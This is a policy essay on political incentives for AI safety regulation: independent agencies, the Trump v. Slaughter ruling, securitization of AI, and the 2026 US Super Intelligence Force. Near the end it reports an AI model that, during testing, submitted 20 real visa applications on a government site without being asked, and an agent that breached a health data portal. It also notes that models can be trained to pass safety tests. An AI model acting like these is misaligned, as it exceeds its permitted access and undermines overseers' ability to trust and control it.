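| Explanation | What we would expect | What happened in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Short terms in office | Politicians act when voters start to care | Many candidates took up AI, but mostly through data centres |
| High discount rates | Little change while official rates stay the same | Attention rose sharply although the rates for regulations stayed the same |
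| Mishandled small probabilities | A vivid incident causes a strong reaction | Public concern grew, but the federal response was voluntary |
| Urgent business | Policy changes once leaders have AI on their agenda | AI reached summits and the White House without producing binding federal safety rules |
| Gains from leading in AI | Leaders accept cheap safety measures but refuse to slow down | Mostly correct, apart from Utah's bill and the sale of chips to China |
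| Leaders reject the estimates | Leaders refuse even cheap measures if they are binding | Mostly correct for Trump, but not for some members of Congress |

The electoral explanation did worse than it seems to in the table, because elections were pushing politicians towards regulation in 2026. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, but he announced a halt to new data centre permits as opposition grew, and still lost. The most powerful opponent of binding rules was Trump, who can't run for president again. He may still care about his party or his reputation, but the next election doesn't explain his opposition well. The events do fit the narrower claim that politicians neglect prevention when voters don't notice it, because many acted quickly once voters were paying attention.

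Discount rates explain hardly any of the change. Britain cut its main discount rate in the same Budget that added money for AI security, but much of that money addresses present dangers, for which the rate barely matters.

If other issues crowding out AI had been the main obstacle, policy should have changed a lot once AI was on the agenda. The five months between the attack on Hugging Face and early December were a short time for legislation, but Congress created a new airport security agency about ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Leaders can act quickly when they agree on a danger, but in 2026 they did not agree about AI.

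Chip exports are the evidence that fits the race explanation least well. A government that wanted above all to stay ahead of China would presumably keep its best chips from China. But in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues cite. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped its H200 shipments. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. Even so, the approvals suggest that the most important near-term gain was sometimes commercial. AP reports that Trump sees the AI industry as a driver of the American stock market as well as critical for global competition.

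Disbelief fits Trump's behaviour best, because it explains why he rejects both a slowdown and binding rules that would cost little. The gains from leading could still be part of the cause, since people tend to doubt a danger when taking it seriously would mean giving up something they want. He may also privately believe something different from what he says in public.

One year is too short to settle the question. The breaches, the companies' calls to slow down, an election and a spying scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive all came within a few months, so it is hard to tell which caused a given response. One president also made many of the American decisions, and another might have responded differently to the same evidence. A bill that required only incident reports and outside testing would be a better test, because it would cost little and not threaten the American lead. If Congress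 passes one in 2027, Trump will have to sign it or explain his veto.

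## Whether independent agencies can protect policy from elections

If Congress passes an AI safety law in 2027, the officials who take office in 2029 could stop enforcing it. One proposed remedy is an independent agency, a public body whose leaders can't easily be dismissed or overruled by elected politicians. Advocates often point to central banks, which in most rich countries set interest rates without needing the government's approval.

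### Why governments gave up control of interest rates

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why even a well-meaning government breaks sound promises. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't protect any houses there. But once the houses exist, building a levee is better than letting them flood. People foresee this, so they build there anyway.

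Inflation can work in a similar way. Unexpected inflation raises employment for a while, because wages lag behind prices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each percentage point of unexpected inflation is worth 4 units to the public, and that inflation itself costs half its square:

benefit = 4 × (actual − expected inflation) − ½ × (actual inflation)²

| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government delivers | Benefit to the public |
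|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | +8 |
| 4% | 4% | −8 |
| 4% | 0% | −16 |

If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the government does better by breaking it, because unexpected inflation raises employment. People who understand this expect 4% inflation from the start, and the government then delivers 4%, because a lower rate would raise unemployment. The country ends up with inflation and no extra employment.

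Kenneth Rogoff, another economist, proposed in 1985 that governments hand the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A banker who counts the harm from inflation double would stop at 2% inflation, which cuts the public's loss from 8 units to 2. But she shouldn't care only about inflation, since the economy sometimes needs help, such as after a jump in oil prices.

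A government that promises to block any AI model that fails a safety test has the same difficulty. By the time a model fails, the company has spent billions on it and a rival may be about to release something similar. The government has good reason to relent, and a company that expects this will spend less on safety. An agency head who worries about catastrophe more than the public does would be more likely to keep the promise.

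In Kydland and Prescott's argument, a government would break its word even if it faced no elections and stayed in power forever. Elections add a temptation to boost the economy just before a vote, which William Nordhaus described in 1975. Delegation can therefore help a government that wants to be strict and fears it will weaken later, but it offers much less to one that never wanted to be strict.

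### Whether independence lowers inflation

In a 1993 paper, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Independence showed no clear relation to growth or unemployment, so low inflation did not seem to require slower growth or higher unemployment.

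The correlation between central bank independence and low inflation among 16 countries may have another cause. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have insisted on stable prices whether or not their central bank was independent. The economist Adam Posen argued that a financial industry opposed to inflation produces both low inflation and independent central banks. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found in 1992 that in poorer countries a central bank's legal independence had little to do with inflation, though inflation was higher where governments often replaced the bank's governor.

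Britain provides a better test. In May 1997 a new government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates, and the long-run inflation rate implied by bond prices soon fell by about half a percentage point. The change of government itself likely explains little of this fall, because investors had expected Labour to win. So independence probably helps, but most of the good evidence comes from countries whose voters already disliked inflation.

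### A target for an AI agency

Statisticians publish inflation every month, and the governor of the Bank of England has to write an open letter when it strays more than one point from the 2% target. A catastrophe that an agency prevents leaves no such record. Suppose an agency either halves a 1% yearly risk or achieves nothing, and both seem equally likely at first. After ten years without a catastrophe, the probability that the agency works has risen only to 51%:

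0.995¹⁰ ÷ (0.995¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁰) = 51%

A whole century without one would raise it to just 62%.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should insulate an agency only if they can give it a goal that others can monitor. "Prevent an AI catastrophe" fails this test, so an AI agency would need substitute measures that others can monitor. Nuclear regulators, for example, use estimates of how often a reactor core might suffer damage, along with records of near misses.

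| Possible measure for AI | Source of the data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of serious incidents | Compulsory reports from companies | Companies may hide incidents, and a quiet year doesn't rule out a sudden catastrophe |
| How often models behave dangerously in tests | The agency's own testing | Companies can train models to pass the tests |
| Time companies take to repair flaws | Agency and company records | Companies may repair easy flaws first |

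Much of this data doesn't exist yet. The Super Intelligence Force, Trump's task force for coordinating AI policy, will examine whether companies should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Testing is also immature. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor explains that testers used to check only whether an agent had, for example, booked the right flight, so they could miss a huge mistake it had made along the way.

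OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a target based on capability. Developers could pass each of a series of thresholds only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, they would have to show that people can monitor the model. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score generally means a more capable model. A published number would make it easier to see whether an agency was enforcing its rules. But perplexity doesn't measure danger, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they hack. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, which would bring back some of the judgment that a single number avoids.

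An agency could fine companies that miss such targets, or it could block their models. The legislature could also make the agency's head explain each failure in public, as the Bank's governor does. This would penalise visible lapses in supervision, though nobody could be sure that fewer lapses meant a lower chance of catastrophe.

### Five existing bodies

Several governments already have bodies that deal with distant or unlikely dangers, and they differ widely in power and protection.

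| Body | Task | Yearly budget | Power to compel | Protection of its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Licenses and inspects reactors | Nearly $1 billion, mostly from fees | Can fine operators and shut plants | Five-year terms; the statute requires a cause for dismissal, but this is probably no longer valid |
| UK Climate Change Committee | Advises on emission limits and reports on progress | A few million pounds | None, but ministers must respond | Dismissal only on limited grounds |
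| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | Advises public bodies on long-term effects | Under £2 million | None, but public bodies must respond | Seven-year term; dismissal only on limited grounds |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests and studies advanced AI | About £66 million | None | None in law |
| US CAISI | Tests advanced AI | $10 million, plus a temporary loan | None | None in law |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the clearest effect on what companies do. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed shut for two years. But in 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection for several weeks. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely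 to save the owner money.

The Climate Change Committee cannot compel governments to act, but they have often followed its advice. In May 2019 it recommended cutting Britain's net emissions to zero by 2050, and Parliament made the target law within two months. Ministers have found it easier to adopt targets than to carry out the policies needed to meet them. In 2023, for instance, Rishi Sunak postponed a ban on new petrol cars by five years. British emissions have roughly halved since 1990, but much of the fall came from closing coal power stations, which carbon prices and cheaper alternatives also encouraged.

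The best-known case in Wales is a proposed motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. Sophie Howe, the first Future Generations Commissioner, opposed it, and the Welsh first minister cancelled it in 2019. He said the cost alone would have been enough reason to cancel it, so her influence on the decision is uncertain.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a ministry, and its influence comes from expertise and access. Transformer reports that the institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute depends on companies' cooperation, which could make it reluctant to criticise them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the organisation as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

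*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply models with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do. But NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the agreements are meant to drive "voluntary product improvements".

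CAISI has had little influence on policy. In 2026 the administration restricted two of Anthropic's models, one of which CAISI seems to have tested a few days earlier. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the test results had little effect.

The White House has also shown how easily it can control such a body. In April 2026 it removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned a few months later, and by November the centre still had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Being closer to the president may bring it more money and prominence, as some people hope, but it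 would then depend even more on one politician's interest.

### What Trump v. Slaughter leaves possible

American law now makes it very hard to give an agency power and also protect its leaders from dismissal. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. By statute he could do so only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he claimed none of these. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

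The majority held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, and that he must therefore be free to dismiss officials who exercise it for him. The FTC exercises that power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. An AI regulator that could block a model would almost certainly do at least one of these. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) concludes that members of the NRC now also serve at the president's pleasure. Trump had already fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

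Chief Justice John Roberts defended the result as more democratic. When officials use power badly, he wrote, the people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". This works when voters can see what officials have done, but the voting studies suggest that voters rarely notice when officials neglect prevention. Roberts also argued that agencies insulated from the president tend to become more dependent on Congress. If he is right, such agencies may still not be free of politics, because members of Congress also face elections and control the agencies' budgets.

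The U.S. Supreme Court left two possible exceptions. One is the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that on the same day, the justices ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, could keep her job while her case continues. The majority relied on a tradition of central banking that goes back to the country's first national banks, and an AI agency would have no such history.

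The other exception may cover bodies that only investigate and inform. Members of a board that tested AI models and published the results, but couldn't give orders, might have protection from dismissal. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Control Over Independent Agencies* (2026) describes this exception as narrow. A federal AI agency could perhaps have protected members or the power to give orders, but probably not both. The ruling doesn't apply to state governments, which can still protect their own regulators unless Congress overrides state AI laws.

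Congress can also make an agency harder to redirect without protecting its leaders from being fired. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members for any decision, or more than a simple majority. If an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the opposition, and needed four votes to relax a safety rule, the president's party couldn't relax it alone, and firing the other two members would still leave it one vote short. But the same requirement would stop the commission from tightening a rule quickly, and courts may decide that Congress can't reserve seats for the opposition.

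### Capture, democratic control and repeal

Critics of independent agencies worry that the industry will control them. The industry association techUK asked for more money for the AI Security Institute before the 2026 Budget and called the increase a "win". OpenAI asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money. Britain's new biosecurity initiative will receive up to £200 million in credits and access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it will rely partly on companies whose products the government may later need to restrict.

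Industry support doesn't prove capture, because a careful company also benefits when a competent regulator checks its rivals. An industry can also capture an ordinary ministry, as happened in Japan before Fukushima. The United States had separated nuclear safety from the promotion of nuclear power in 1974, when Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. CAISI is still part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth, and Transformer reports that some legislators have considered moving it elsewhere. But Davis-Besse shows that a separate regulator can still put a company's finances first.

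A more basic objection is that unelected experts shouldn't decide how much danger a country accepts. Defenders of central banks answer a similar objection by saying that experts only choose how to meet a goal that politicians set. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Similarly, a legislature could decide how much risk it will tolerate and leave an agency to judge whether an AI model exceeds that level.

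This reply is weaker for AI. Nobody can measure the risk precisely, so the agency's choice of method could matter more than the legislature's choice of goal. Blocking a model could also affect the armed forces or relations with China, which voters reasonably expect elected leaders to handle. One compromise would let the legislature overrule the agency, but only by a public vote after receiving the agency's evidence.

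The best-supported objection to independent agencies is that a later government can undo them. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and didn't replace him when his term ended in 2006. Hungary made its own commissioner a deputy to the general ombudsman in 2012. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the leader of Britain's Conservative Party, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which created the Climate Change Committee. Governments can also weaken an agency without changing the law, by leaving posts unfilled. The committee had no permanent chair for about two years after 2023.

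Politicians can undo a central bank's independence too, but investors often punish them at once. When President Erdoğan dismissed the head of Turkey's central bank in March 2021, the lira fell by as much as 15%. No market reacts this way when a government weakens an AI agency, and if anything, AI companies' shares might rise.

### Who would create the agency

Politicians who care mainly about the next election have little obvious reason to create an agency that restrains them, but they sometimes do so when they gain something quickly. Britain's government won credibility with investors within days of giving up control of interest rates in 1997. A party that expects to lose power may also want to limit what its successor can do. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with only a handful of votes against, when the main parties were competing to look green.

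Crises are another opportunity for reform. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Gabriel Recchia and Haydn Belfield, who study risk at Cambridge, note that major changes to political systems typically come only after a catastrophe. They argue that governments needn't wait for one, and cite Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future as an existing attempt to plan ahead. The committee advises on legislation but can't block it.

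The AI incidents of 2026 led to some action of this kind. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that Britain announced its security package two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The government was also "examining stronger legal protections", according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), but it created no independent regulator.

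The United States responded with a task force that had 120 days to write a report for the president. Presidents can easily create and disband task forces, and Lori Trahan complained that the response lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

Legislators can prepare for the next crisis by having a bill ready. The House bill that would double CAISI's budget would also write CAISI's duties into law and require a study of whether to make it a separate agency within the Commerce Department. Passing the bill wouldn't protect the director from dismissal, but a future administration would need Congress's approval to abolish CAISI.

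### Levies, audits and automatic triggers

A commitment device is an arrangement that makes it harder for later office-holders to abandon a policy. Some of these devices depend less on any official being independent.

An earmarked levy would fund an AI agency without making it compete with hospitals or schools for money. A charge of 0.1% on $100 billion of spending on AI computing would raise $100 million a year, the amount Obernolte thinks CAISI needs. The NRC already gets most of its budget from fees, but Congress still has to approve the spending. Earmarked money can also sit unused. From 1983, American utilities paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards a permanent store for nuclear waste. The fund grew to more than $30 billion, but politicians halted plans for the site in Nevada and no store has opened.

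Compulsory audits would move some checking outside government. AI companies already invite independent evaluators, but the companies can limit what they see and stop using them. Under a draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan, the largest developers would need an auditor licensed by CAISI, but according to Transformer, they wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

Who pays an auditor strongly affects what the auditor reports. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when they were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to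 pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. This is unusually good evidence for a change that needs no independent agency, but pollution is much easier to recheck than the safety of an AI model.

An automatic trigger sets the response in advance. For example, a law could require a developer to stop training a model that passes a capability threshold until an auditor approves its safeguards. Politicians would then have to act to let the company continue, rather than to stop it, and voters could see which of them had intervened.

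American budget law shows what happens to such triggers when they become painful. In 1985 Congress ordered automatic spending cuts whenever the deficit exceeded a yearly target. It loosened the targets in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990. The original version also failed in court, because Congress could remove the official who calculated the cuts. A trigger for AI would have a similar weakness, since someone has to certify that a model has passed the threshold, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably fire a federal official who did so. Licensed private auditors would be harder to remove, provided the AI companies couldn't choose or dismiss them either.

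## Whether treating AI as a security threat overcomes short horizons

Independent agencies and automatic triggers depend on a legislature that already wants to act. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe hope to make legislatures want to act by treating AI as a security threat, because governments that put off sea walls and pandemic plans rarely put off defence.

Political scientists use the term "securitization" for treating an issue as a security threat. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how it works. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, such as a nation. If the relevant audience agrees, it tolerates measures that it would normally reject. The theory applies whether or not the danger is as large as the speaker claims.

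The American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 fits this description. President George W. Bush declared that terrorists threatened the country and its way of life. Congress was his most important audience, and only one member voted against authorising military force. The measures that followed included detention without trial and secret collection of phone records. If Congress had refused, Bush's speeches would have been only a "securitizing move", the theory's name for a declaration that the audience hasn't accepted.

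Later scholars, including Thierry Balzacq, complained that the theory is vague about who the audience is. This matters a lot for AI, because a president can act on a threat most voters ignore or block action on one most of them accept.

### When the thing to protect is humanity

In 2009 Buzan and Wæver added the idea of macrosecuritization, in which one threat organises the security policy of many countries, as the Cold War did. In the version most relevant to AI, the thing to protect is humanity. No country can protect humanity alone, so the great powers are the audience that has to agree.

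In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) conclude that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change, meaning to have them treated as security threats to all humanity, has failed so far. They also complain that scholars have neglected these failures and explained them case by case.

In his doctoral thesis, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears argued that leaders can describe the same technology as a danger to humanity or to their nation. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a tribute, reproduces his summary of the argument. He held that when the national description prevails, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the technology. In his account, three things influence which description prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence the domestic groups promoting each description have over the state, and what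 leaders themselves believe.

One of his cases is the attempt to control atomic energy after the Second World War. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry and offered to give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side's plan would have left the other ahead for a while. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

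The great powers did agree to ban biological weapons in a 1972 treaty, but American officials had already concluded that such weapons added little for a country with nuclear missiles. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly went on making the weapons. Great powers may therefore find it easiest to protect humanity from a weapon when they don't much want it themselves.

Sears's last case is AI, where his account predicts failure because China is catching up with the United States and American leaders expect large gains from staying ahead. But three cases are few, and the three causes in his theory are so broad that they could fit almost any outcome.

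### The case for calling AI a security threat

Governments fund defence despite many of the pressures that hold down spending on prevention. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that American nuclear forces would cost about $95 billion a year over the following decade. Presidents of both parties have funded these forces, even though their main purpose is to deter an attack that has never happened and voters see nothing if deterrence works.

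A government that sees a strategic need can also find money quickly. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) compares the costs of large scientific projects. The Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of American GDP at their peaks. That would now be about $124 billion a year, more than twelve thousand times CAISI's budget. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator with no military purpose, cost about $475 million a year to build, and several countries shared the cost.

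Security agencies also keep most of their staff when governments change. In 1991 Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to pay for securing and dismantling nuclear weapons in the collapsing Soviet Union. The programme continued for more than two decades under presidents of both parties and helped deactivate over 7,000 warheads. This example is encouraging for AI because Congress treated the poorly guarded weapons as the threat and paid to make a former enemy's arsenal safer.

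Some evidence suggests that treating AI as a security threat works on the Trump administration, which has dismissed warnings of catastrophe. In 2026 Anthropic built a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding flaws in computer code. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that both the company and the administration at first tried to restrict access to it. Defence against hacking with AI then became a national security priority. Government Executive (2026) reports that an order Trump signed in June encourages developers to submit powerful models for a 30-day government review before release. The review is voluntary, but the administration had offered less in response to warnings about extinction.

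Declaring an emergency makes a danger matter before the next election, so even a leader who thinks only four years ahead has a reason to act, but it doesn't make politicians look further ahead. This suits a threat that is already visible, such as hacking. It suits AI catastrophe less well if the danger lasts for decades, because people can't treat something as an emergency indefinitely. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, wanted security policy to protect humankind over several generations, which would require far more of politicians than an emergency does.

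### The case against

A government that treats AI as a matter of national security can decide that the threat is a rival getting ahead. It will then take AI more seriously but be even less willing to slow down.

This example uses invented numbers and the imaginary country whose safety measure is worth $10 trillion. At first, its officials treat the danger as half as likely as it really is and expect little gain from leading the AI race. The security campaign persuades them to use the true probability, but it also triples the gain they expect from leading.

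| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the protection | $5 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Race payoff lost by slowing down | $4 trillion | $12 trillion |
| Net value of a measure that slows AI | $1 trillion | Minus $2 trillion |
| Net value of an equally protective measure that keeps the lead | $5 trillion | $10 trillion |

The campaign to treat AI as a security threat strengthens the case for measures such as testing models or protecting them from theft, but it undermines the case for slowing AI development. Whether it helps therefore depends on whether these measures are enough to make advanced AI safe.

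Levin and Maas expected a sudden change of this kind. In 2020 they thought governments gave up fairly little by cooperating on AI, because no one could see a route to AI as capable as people in every field. Once a government believes that enough money will get it there quickly, it has a strong reason to abandon cooperation and build the AI as fast as it can. The Manhattan Project and Apollo, their two examples of huge budgets, support this worry because the money sped up both projects.

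In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that belief in an arms race could by itself raise the risk, by discouraging coordination and safety precautions. They quote an American government commission on AI and national security, which wanted to protect the country's lead over others and warned that "America's technological predominance" was under threat.

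Jinghan Zeng argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that China's central government similarly presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local officials, companies and the public. He traced this to historical anxiety about falling behind in technology and to the Communist Party's concern for its own hold on power. In Europe, Daniel Mügge's *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023) examined how geopolitical rivalry has entered rules that were once mainly about markets and rights. The EU's main AI safety law, the AI Act, doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so treating a system as a security matter can exempt it from that law.

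Governments may also come to depend on the technology they fear. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article on the history of the atomic bomb, describes reliance on nuclear weapons as a recipe for catastrophe in the long run, although states adopted and kept them for their perceived benefits. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that national security thinking gave rival powers an intellectual justification for deterrence and obscured the danger to humanity. Something similar could happen with AI, because armed forces that rely on the best models will want better ones. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

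Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. After 2001 the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls, and the public learned of it only through a 2013 leak. A federal privacy board then found no terrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. If intelligence agencies test AI models in secret, outside researchers can't check whether the tests measure the right things or whether companies fixed any flaws found.

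Emergency powers can also last too long. Presidents were still using the 2001 authorisation of military force more than a decade later, against groups that did not exist when Congress passed it. In *Existential security*, a reply to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether a policy of this kind would safeguard humanity or globalise power. A government could excuse a great deal by claiming to be saving everyone.

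Safety measures may not outlast the government that introduced them, even when the agencies responsible for them do. In 2024 Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that included an instruction for the American AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of new models before their release. Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026 and ordered the security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Particle.news' *Trump Orders Rapid AI Integration Across U.S. Military and Intelligence*.

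### Five attempts to present AI as a threat

Since 2023, companies, researchers and governments have described AI as a threat several times, and the threat they named has varied a lot.

| Event | Threat | Who accepted it | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Extinction from AI | Some European leaders, at least in words | A summit and voluntary testing |
| Britain renames its institute, February 2025 | Criminals and hostile states using AI | British ministers | A team on criminal misuse |
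| The United States renames its institute, June 2025 | Misuse, foreign AI systems and foreign regulation | The Trump administration | Voluntary testing, including of Chinese models |
| Security Council briefing, September 2026 | Loss of control and biological weapons | Britain, France and China in part | None by the Council |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Hacking, biological threats and losing the lead | Trump and his security officials | A 120-day study and voluntary guidance |

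The 2023 statement comes closest to macrosecuritization. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, asked the world in a single sentence to make the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement named no enemy country, and its signatories included Hinton, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Ursula von der Leyen quoted it in a speech that September, and Britain held the Bletchley summit in November. However, a month before the statement, Britain had already announced £100 million for the team that became its AI Safety Institute, so the statement did not prompt that funding.

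The nearest thing to an extraordinary measure came in October 2023, when Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report safety tests of their largest models. In his order, he justified this mainly on national security grounds. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyber attacks and fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also insisted that its work would not change. Since then the institute has gained money and launched its programme on alignment, so in Britain the security label has at least not prevented more work on controlling AI. Britain has less to gain from an AI race than the United States,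 because most of the leading AI companies are American. This probably makes it easier for British ministers to treat AI itself as the danger.

The American institute also dropped "Safety" from its name and became CAISI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He asked the centre to test for cyber and biological dangers, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems, and protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. In one of its early published evaluations, the centre rated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek below American ones. Its budget stayed the same, so spending gives no sign that the new name brought more safety effort.

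Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Amodei called the control of AI "the most important global security issue facing the world today" at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. He asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing, and international reporting of serious incidents. Altman argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

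The reactions followed Sears's account fairly closely. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), France wanted an international framework, China called for emergency response mechanisms and stronger regulation, and Britain said protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. The United States opposed a global regulator. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and promised to keep the American lead over China. The United States can veto any Council resolution, so the others could not have imposed limits without it.

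The United States and China agreed on their channel for AI incidents that same week, but The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* shows that they had been discussing it before the leaders met. The briefing therefore deserves little credit for the agreement.

### What the Super Intelligence Force has done

Trump formally treated AI as a security problem by putting his intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. But he made keeping America's lead the force's first task. Clayton combined the two aims, saying that "not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks, particularly from our adversaries", as Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports. If losing the lead is itself a danger, almost any safety measure that causes delay looks dangerous.

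Its charter is broader than that remark. It lists threats to the homeland, civil liberties, biosecurity and the water supply, along with the possible effects of too much regulation, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report based on a copy obtained by Politico. At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists "model control and accountability" as one of the study's three subjects, so loss of control is on the agenda. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's previous AI adviser, will lead the study.

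The group's first case involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form during testing. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it without being asked. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The task force then said companies must disclose such incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification."

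No federal law clearly requires this. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) report that OpenAI waited a month before telling Australia that an agent had breached its health data portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, but Fischer and Presta point out that American hacking law requires proof of intentional access. That is hard to establish when an AI system acts by itself.

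Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, is designing a system for companies to report incidents. His department's strategy puts speed ahead of perfect alignment, which may affect how strict the system is. The day after the first meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary advice on handling incidents. On 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, Michael described progress on reporting standards, and members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and others to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

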